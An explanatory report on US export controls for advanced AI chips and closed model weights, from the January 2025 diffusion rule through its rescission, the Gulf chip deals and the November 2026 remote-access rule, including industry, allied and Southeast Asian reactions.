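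A developer could not avoid the threshold simply by training a smaller model on the output of a large closed one. If more than 10 percent of the training operations used unpublished data from a single model, the developer had to include the operations that generated the data. If that model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to include the operations used to train it. Suppose a company trains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of them on unpublished text from a closed model that took 8 × 10^25 operations to train. The total is at least 1.3 × 10^26, so the new model is controlled.

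BIS would review licence applications for controlled weights under a presumption of denial if the recipient or its parent was based outside tier 1. Under the only licence exception, AIA, a company based in tier 1 could receive weights anywhere outside tier 3 if it stored them in a facility that met the cyber, physical and personnel conditions above, even if the facility had no VEU approval. An American developer could therefore keep its model in its own secure data centre in Singapore, but could not give a copy to a Singaporean company without a licence. BIS also exempted access by permanent employees of tier 1 companies, because US law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign colleague as an export.

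The control also covered models trained abroad. If a French developer used controlled chips under US jurisdiction to train a closed model above the threshold, the developer needed US permission to send the weights to a Brazilian company. Further training on other chips did not remove that requirement. BIS also warned cloud providers that they might be aiding a violation if they trained a controlled model for a company with a parent outside tier 1. Providers had to ask whether the customer planned to export the weights.

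### Open weights and the moving threshold

BIS left open-weight models uncontrolled. It knew of none trained with more than 10^26 operations, and judged that for the time being their benefits outweighed the risks. Small research groups could use them to study safety and defend against cyberattacks, and small companies had built leading translation tools on them. A developer could also take an open model and train it further in private. The result stayed outside the control up to 2.5 × 10^25 additional operations, or more if the threshold rose. (BIS's introduction to the rule gives this figure as 2 × 10^25, apparently by mistake.)

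The threshold could rise as open models improved, because BIS reasoned that nobody would have reason to steal a closed model if a better one was free. Officials would estimate how many operations it took to match the best open model using the most efficient published methods, and closed models trained with fewer operations would be exempt. If the estimate was 4 × 10^26, a closed model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations could go anywhere that other export rules allowed, and a company could train an open model further with up to 10^26 additional operations. Developers could rely on official guidance or ask BIS to classify a particular model.

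BIS had promised in the rule's introduction to exempt any closed model less powerful than the best open one, but the legal test depended on the number of operations used in training. If efficient methods produced an excellent open model with only 5 × 10^25 operations, a closed model trained inefficiently with 1.5 × 10^26 might be worse but, on a literal reading, would remain controlled.

### Does the threshold still measure capability?

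In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) argued that regulators had based rules of this kind on the increasingly outdated assumption that developers made models more capable mainly through larger pretraining. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. By early 2025, developers were reportedly disappointed with the returns from this approach. They were getting better results from "reasoning" models, which use more computation to work through a problem before they answer.

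The objection is only partly right about ECCN 4E091. BIS counted all training, including the additional training after pretraining that produces a reasoning model. Its provisions on generated data would probably also have covered much of the computation a model uses to produce practice answers for its own training. They did not cover computation during use, so a model just below the threshold could become more capable in practice if its user let it work for longer, with no change to its weights. However, the longer work requires chips, which the rule limited separately.

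Improving efficiency was a bigger problem for the threshold. In January 2025, a week after BIS released the rule, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a reasoning model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and coding. By BIS's formula, the pretraining behind R1 took about 3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the threshold. A company could have built a closed model of similar ability and exported its weights without a licence under ECCN 4E091. The rule allowed the threshold to rise with open models but had no mechanism for lowering it as methods improved. BIS said only that it would consider better measures when they became available.

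R1 also showed that the United States did not control how quickly open models improved. A Chinese developer could publish a model for anyone to download, and an American developer could do the same with its best model, because BIS expressly allowed intentional publication. The control was therefore useful only for closed models, and only while they were ahead of the best open ones. If open models were six months behind, the control could delay the spread of a given level of capability by about six months. That delay might still be valuable if the capability was help with a biological weapon and defenders used the time well, but it is much weaker than the permanent protection that BIS's warnings about theft might suggest.

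## Objections, withdrawal and the rules that followed

### Who opposed the rule and who defended it

Companies that sell AI chips or rent them out led the opposition. Ken Glueck, an executive vice president at Oracle, attacked a draft on the company's blog on 5 January 2025, predicting that it would give most of the world market to Chinese competitors. When BIS released the rule eight days later, Nvidia's vice president for government affairs, Ned Finkle, called it a "regulatory morass" that would do nothing for US security.

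Microsoft objected to less of the framework. Its president, Brad Smith, said in January that the company could meet the security standards. In a blog post on 27 February, he asked the Trump administration to keep those standards and drop the limits on quantity. This position suited Microsoft, whose plans in Malaysia would have put it at the 7 percent limit for a single tier 2 country.

Anthropic supported the rule in a submission of 30 April 2025 but asked BIS to lower the small-order limit and to let tier 2 countries with secure data centres buy more chips through agreements between governments. It also wanted more money for enforcement. Lennart Heim of RAND defended the basic bargain, in which other countries would get American chips in return for security commitments. Anthropic had a commercial interest too, since it competes with Chinese developers who rent chips abroad.

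### Would capped countries have bought Chinese chips?

Smith argued that customers who could not count on American supply would turn to other suppliers, and that the rule would benefit China's AI industry. Heim and other supporters replied that China had few advanced chips to export, because US controls on chipmaking equipment limited its output and Chinese developers wanted all the chips it made.

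The figures for 2025 favour the supporters. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the Trump administration's head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend AI chips that year, and that most or all would stay in China. Even if all 200,000 had been Ascend 910Cs, which have a TPP of about 12,500, they would have matched about 158,000 H100s, or roughly three country allocations. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a project with 3,000 Ascend chips, but the government soon retracted the announcement. Those chips would have equalled less than 5 percent of the computing power Malaysia could have licensed under its cap.

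Smith's argument is harder to dismiss over a longer period. A government planning data centres for the 2030s has to consider who will supply its chips then, and Chinese chip output may grow. BIS could have raised the caps if Chinese exports had appeared, but buyers would have had to trust it to do so in time.

### The allies in tier 2

The European Commission protested on the day the rule was released, in a joint statement by Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, the commissioners for technology and trade. They argued that the European Union was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Only ten of the EU's 27 members were in tier 1, so the rule divided the EU's single market. A German company could have bought any number of chips for Frankfurt under the main exception, but would have needed a licence or VEU approval to build a large data centre in Warsaw. Poland's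 digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, also objected publicly.

Even with a doubled cap, Poland would have faced a limit that Germany did not, though supporters could answer that few countries with caps would ever have reached them.

### Haste and complexity

Finkle complained that officials had drafted more than 200 pages in secret. BIS allowed four months for comments and could have corrected the text before companies had to follow it, which answers part of the complaint about haste.

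The complaint about complexity has more support. The rule contradicted itself in several places and contained apparent drafting errors. Large American companies could pay lawyers to work through these problems, but a cloud company in a country that had never dealt with chip controls would have struggled.

### The May 2025 announcement

On 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date and the comment deadline, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule. According to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025), Kessler told enforcement officials not to enforce it in the meantime.

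BIS adopted many of the critics' arguments. According to Kharon, a company that researches sanctions and trade risks, the agency said the rule "would have stifled American innovation" and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". Commerce promised a much simpler replacement, but Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* noted that the announcement included no date for the replacement and no details of what it would contain.

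BIS issued three guidance documents the same day. One covered companies that use American chips to train AI models for customers based in China or other embargoed countries. Supplying the chips could require a licence if the supplier knew the model would be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, but a supplier without such knowledge could still serve a Chinese customer.

In another document, BIS listed warning signs of diversion, such as hidden Chinese ownership or a residential delivery address. In the third, it warned that Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D had probably been made in breach of US controls, so anyone who used them without authorisation risked breaking US law. BIS could therefore make Chinese chips legally risky to buy, which gave it a second answer to the fear that other countries would turn to them.

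### Agreements with individual governments

The Trump administration then negotiated with governments one at a time, starting in the Gulf. During President Trump's visit in May 2025, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. In November 2025 Commerce authorised G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 processors each, subject to security and reporting requirements.

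At about 60,000 TPP per processor, each company's allowance came to 2.1 billion TPP, or about 133,000 H100s. That exceeds the 2025 rule's licensing cap for a whole tier 2 country, even when doubled. It is much closer to the limit for an approved operator, since a National VEU could have held 1.58 billion TPP in that quarter and 2.7 billion from April 2026. If BIS would have approved the Gulf companies under the old rule, they gained less from the change of policy than one would expect from headlines about scrapped caps.

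Licences for the Emirates, however, carried a condition that the 2025 rule did not contain. According to Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*, the country had to invest one dollar in American AI infrastructure for every dollar it spent on its own. Tom's Hardware reasoned that such terms would double the cost of American hardware for other countries. This overstates the burden, because an investor in an American data centre owns something that may earn a return. The terms would still exclude countries without the Emirates' spare capital.

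Bargaining country by country also brought back a problem officials had hoped to solve with the 2025 rule, because governments seeking a deal like the Emirates' had no published standard to meet. Under the rule, companies could read the security conditions in advance and prepare for them.

### A worldwide plan that Commerce dropped

In late February 2026 Commerce sent a draft replacement to other agencies. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reported that the draft would have required US approval for AI chip exports anywhere in the world. Tom's Hardware described a structure based on the size of the order:

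- Orders of up to 1,000 GB300 processors would get a quicker review. That is about 60 million TPP, more than twice the annual small-order limit in the 2025 rule.
- Medium-sized projects would need clearance before they could apply for a licence, and would have to disclose their business activities and possibly accept inspections.
- Clusters of 200,000 or more GB300s under one operator in one country would need talks between governments and a commitment to invest in American AI infrastructure. That is about 12 billion TPP, or 15 of the old country allocations.

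Commerce denied that it was bringing back the 2025 rule, which it called "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous". The denial was fair in one respect, since the reported plan had no national caps or country tiers. But the plan would have been stricter than the 2025 rule for the 18 allies, whose companies could have bought unlimited numbers of chips under that rule's main exception.

Commerce withdrew the draft on 13 March without giving a reason, and a US official told Reuters that it "was always a draft" (Freifeld, 2026). Three days later the department invited American companies to propose packages of chips, models and other AI technology for export. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) interpreted the two efforts as combining tighter review of chips with promotion of American systems.

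### Eighteen months on the books

A press release cannot repeal a regulation, so the January 2025 rule remained law until BIS published a rescission in the Federal Register. In the meantime, exporters depended on a promise of non-enforcement that BIS could have withdrawn. They also had to work out which controls the promise covered, because the rule had reorganised older controls as well as adding new ones.

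The most serious doubt concerned foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Under the headquarters test, exporters had needed a licence to send them advanced chips since November 2023. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that, for data centre chips, the 2025 rule moved this requirement into the same section as the new worldwide licence requirement. When BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, some exporters asked whether it had also suspended the older one.

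The question became urgent on 29 May 2026, when an anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" began to circulate in Washington. Its author alleged that nothing now stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips through subsidiaries abroad, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). Tech Times also reported that Chinese technology companies' subsidiaries in Singapore, Malaysia and elsewhere had obtained chips, assuming they needed no licence.

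Two days later, on 31 May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) issued guidance stating that the headquarters requirement was older than the diffusion rule and had remained in force throughout. Non-enforcement applied only to shipments for buyers not covered by that requirement. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies that License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* attributes the guidance to questions from industry.

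BIS had the better legal argument, since the requirement already existed and the 2025 rule had only moved it. But an exporter could discover this only by comparing old and new versions of the regulations, and BIS had let the uncertainty last for a year. Officials disagreed among themselves about whether they had opened a gap in the rules. BIS let data centres that had received chips without the necessary licence keep using them until further notice, as Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* points out. BIS did not extend this leniency to the companies that had sold the chips, and Tech Times warned that they could be liable for sales as far back as November 2023.

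### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security formally ended the diffusion rule with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November. It removed the worldwide licence requirement, most of the exceptions and the control on model weights. Exporters again needed licences for the countries covered before 2025, including the Gulf states.

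According to Morrison Foerster, BIS kept two parts of the 2025 rule: the manufacturing exception (ACM) and worldwide jurisdiction over advanced chips made abroad with American technology.

The main new control concerns rented computing power. BIS concluded in 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Chinese companies could therefore legally rent chips they could not import. In 2026 BIS attached the new requirement to the chips instead of the rental service. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies from embargoed countries or Macau. If a data centre starts serving such customers after receiving its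 chips, its owner or operator needs the licence.

Twelve million TPP is about 760 H100s or 200 GB300 processors, and the GB300s would fill fewer than three racks. At 40 percent of their rated speed, 760 H100s would take about ten years to perform 10^26 operations, but less than four months to perform the roughly 3 × 10^24 used to pretrain the model behind DeepSeek's R1. The limit therefore rules out frontier-scale training on rented chips without a licence, but an efficient developer could still train a model on the scale of R1. BIS counts linked data centres together, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading one customer's work across them.

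BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos or products for users. The exemption matters to ByteDance, whose TikTok app depends on these systems and which also develops language models. An operator that rents chips to a company like ByteDance will need to know whether the company is using them for recommendations or to develop language models.

The second new control requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers to have "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt, provided that BIS receives monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). In *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, the law firm Jenner & Block had listed targeted controls on Southeast Asia among the possible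 replacements.

BIS also made it harder for chip factories to treat an advanced chip as uncontrolled. Factories must presume that certain advanced chips are meant for data centres, and they have fewer ways to rebut that presumption if the designer comes from a country subject to a licence requirement.

| | January 2025 rule | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Where chips need a licence | Everywhere, with exceptions | Countries licensed before 2025, plus five more |
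| National caps | 790 million TPP for most tier 2 countries | None |
| Small orders | No licence up to 26.9 million TPP a year per customer | Exception removed |
| American companies in Malaysia | Universal VEU approval or a licence for large orders | No country-based licence, but monthly reports |
| Renting chips to Chinese companies | Limits on frontier training, through conditions on buyers | Licence above 12 million TPP, except for recommender systems |
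| Closed model weights | Licence from 10^26 training operations | No control |
| Manufacturing exception | Created | Kept |
| Foreign-made advanced chips | US jurisdiction worldwide | Kept |
| Time to comply | About four months | Immediate for new shipments; 90 days for existing rentals |

The changes affect buyers differently. A Malaysian university that wanted 400 H100s could have used the small-order exception in 2025, but now needs a licence. A Malaysian cloud company also needs one, although it no longer has to compete for a share of a national cap. An American company can build there without a country-based licence or a limit on its share of computing power abroad, as long as it does not rent too much of that power to Chinese customers. Ordinary buyers in India, Poland and Switzerland no longer face the licence requirement that the 2025 rule introduced.

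### Reactions to the new rule

Some of the old complaints about procedure apply again. BIS issued 132 pages without prior notice and comment, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), and gave exporters less time to prepare than in 2025. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security credited the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

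Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) criticised BIS for publishing no country-by-country evidence for its choice of the five countries. BIS had not published such evidence for the tiers either. Morrison Foerster also found some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier rentals to Chinese companies "contestable", which could matter to operators that had relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions.

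The commercial effects came quickly. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reported that the chip research firm SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled by 4 December, including delayed deals that may go ahead once companies have licences. Nvidia had reportedly told partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and banks had put related loans on hold. SemiAnalysis also estimated that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China, nearly as much as the 1.7 gigawatts of advanced AI capacity once planned for Malaysia. If that estimate is right, diversion was a much larger problem than the scattered reports BIS cited in 2025 showed.

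Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, first urged cooperation, saying on 18 November that data centres should comply with US AI chip rules, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). He planned to inform all 117 approved projects of the requirements, but said Malaysia had received no evidence that tenants had re-exported chips illegally. Malaysia was already investigating the local unit of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that US officials suspect of helping to evade the controls, which Megaspeed denies.

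Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim took a firmer position on 1 December. He accepted conditions on American companies but rejected similar ones for Chinese and other foreign investors, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). He said the US condition required American companies to export chips made in Malaysia only to the United States. The November rule has no such requirement, so he may have misunderstood it or been referring to a separate demand in the trade talks.

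Singapore began its own review, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026) reported. By 6 December Anwar had raised the restrictions with Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, and told two ministers to ask chip manufacturers how the restrictions would affect them. He said tens of thousands of Malaysian workers could be affected. According to The Straits Times' *Malaysian PM Anwar wants ministers to assess impact of US chip restrictions* (2026), he also hoped to discuss the restrictions with Indonesia's president, because a common position among Southeast Asian countries would strengthen their case.
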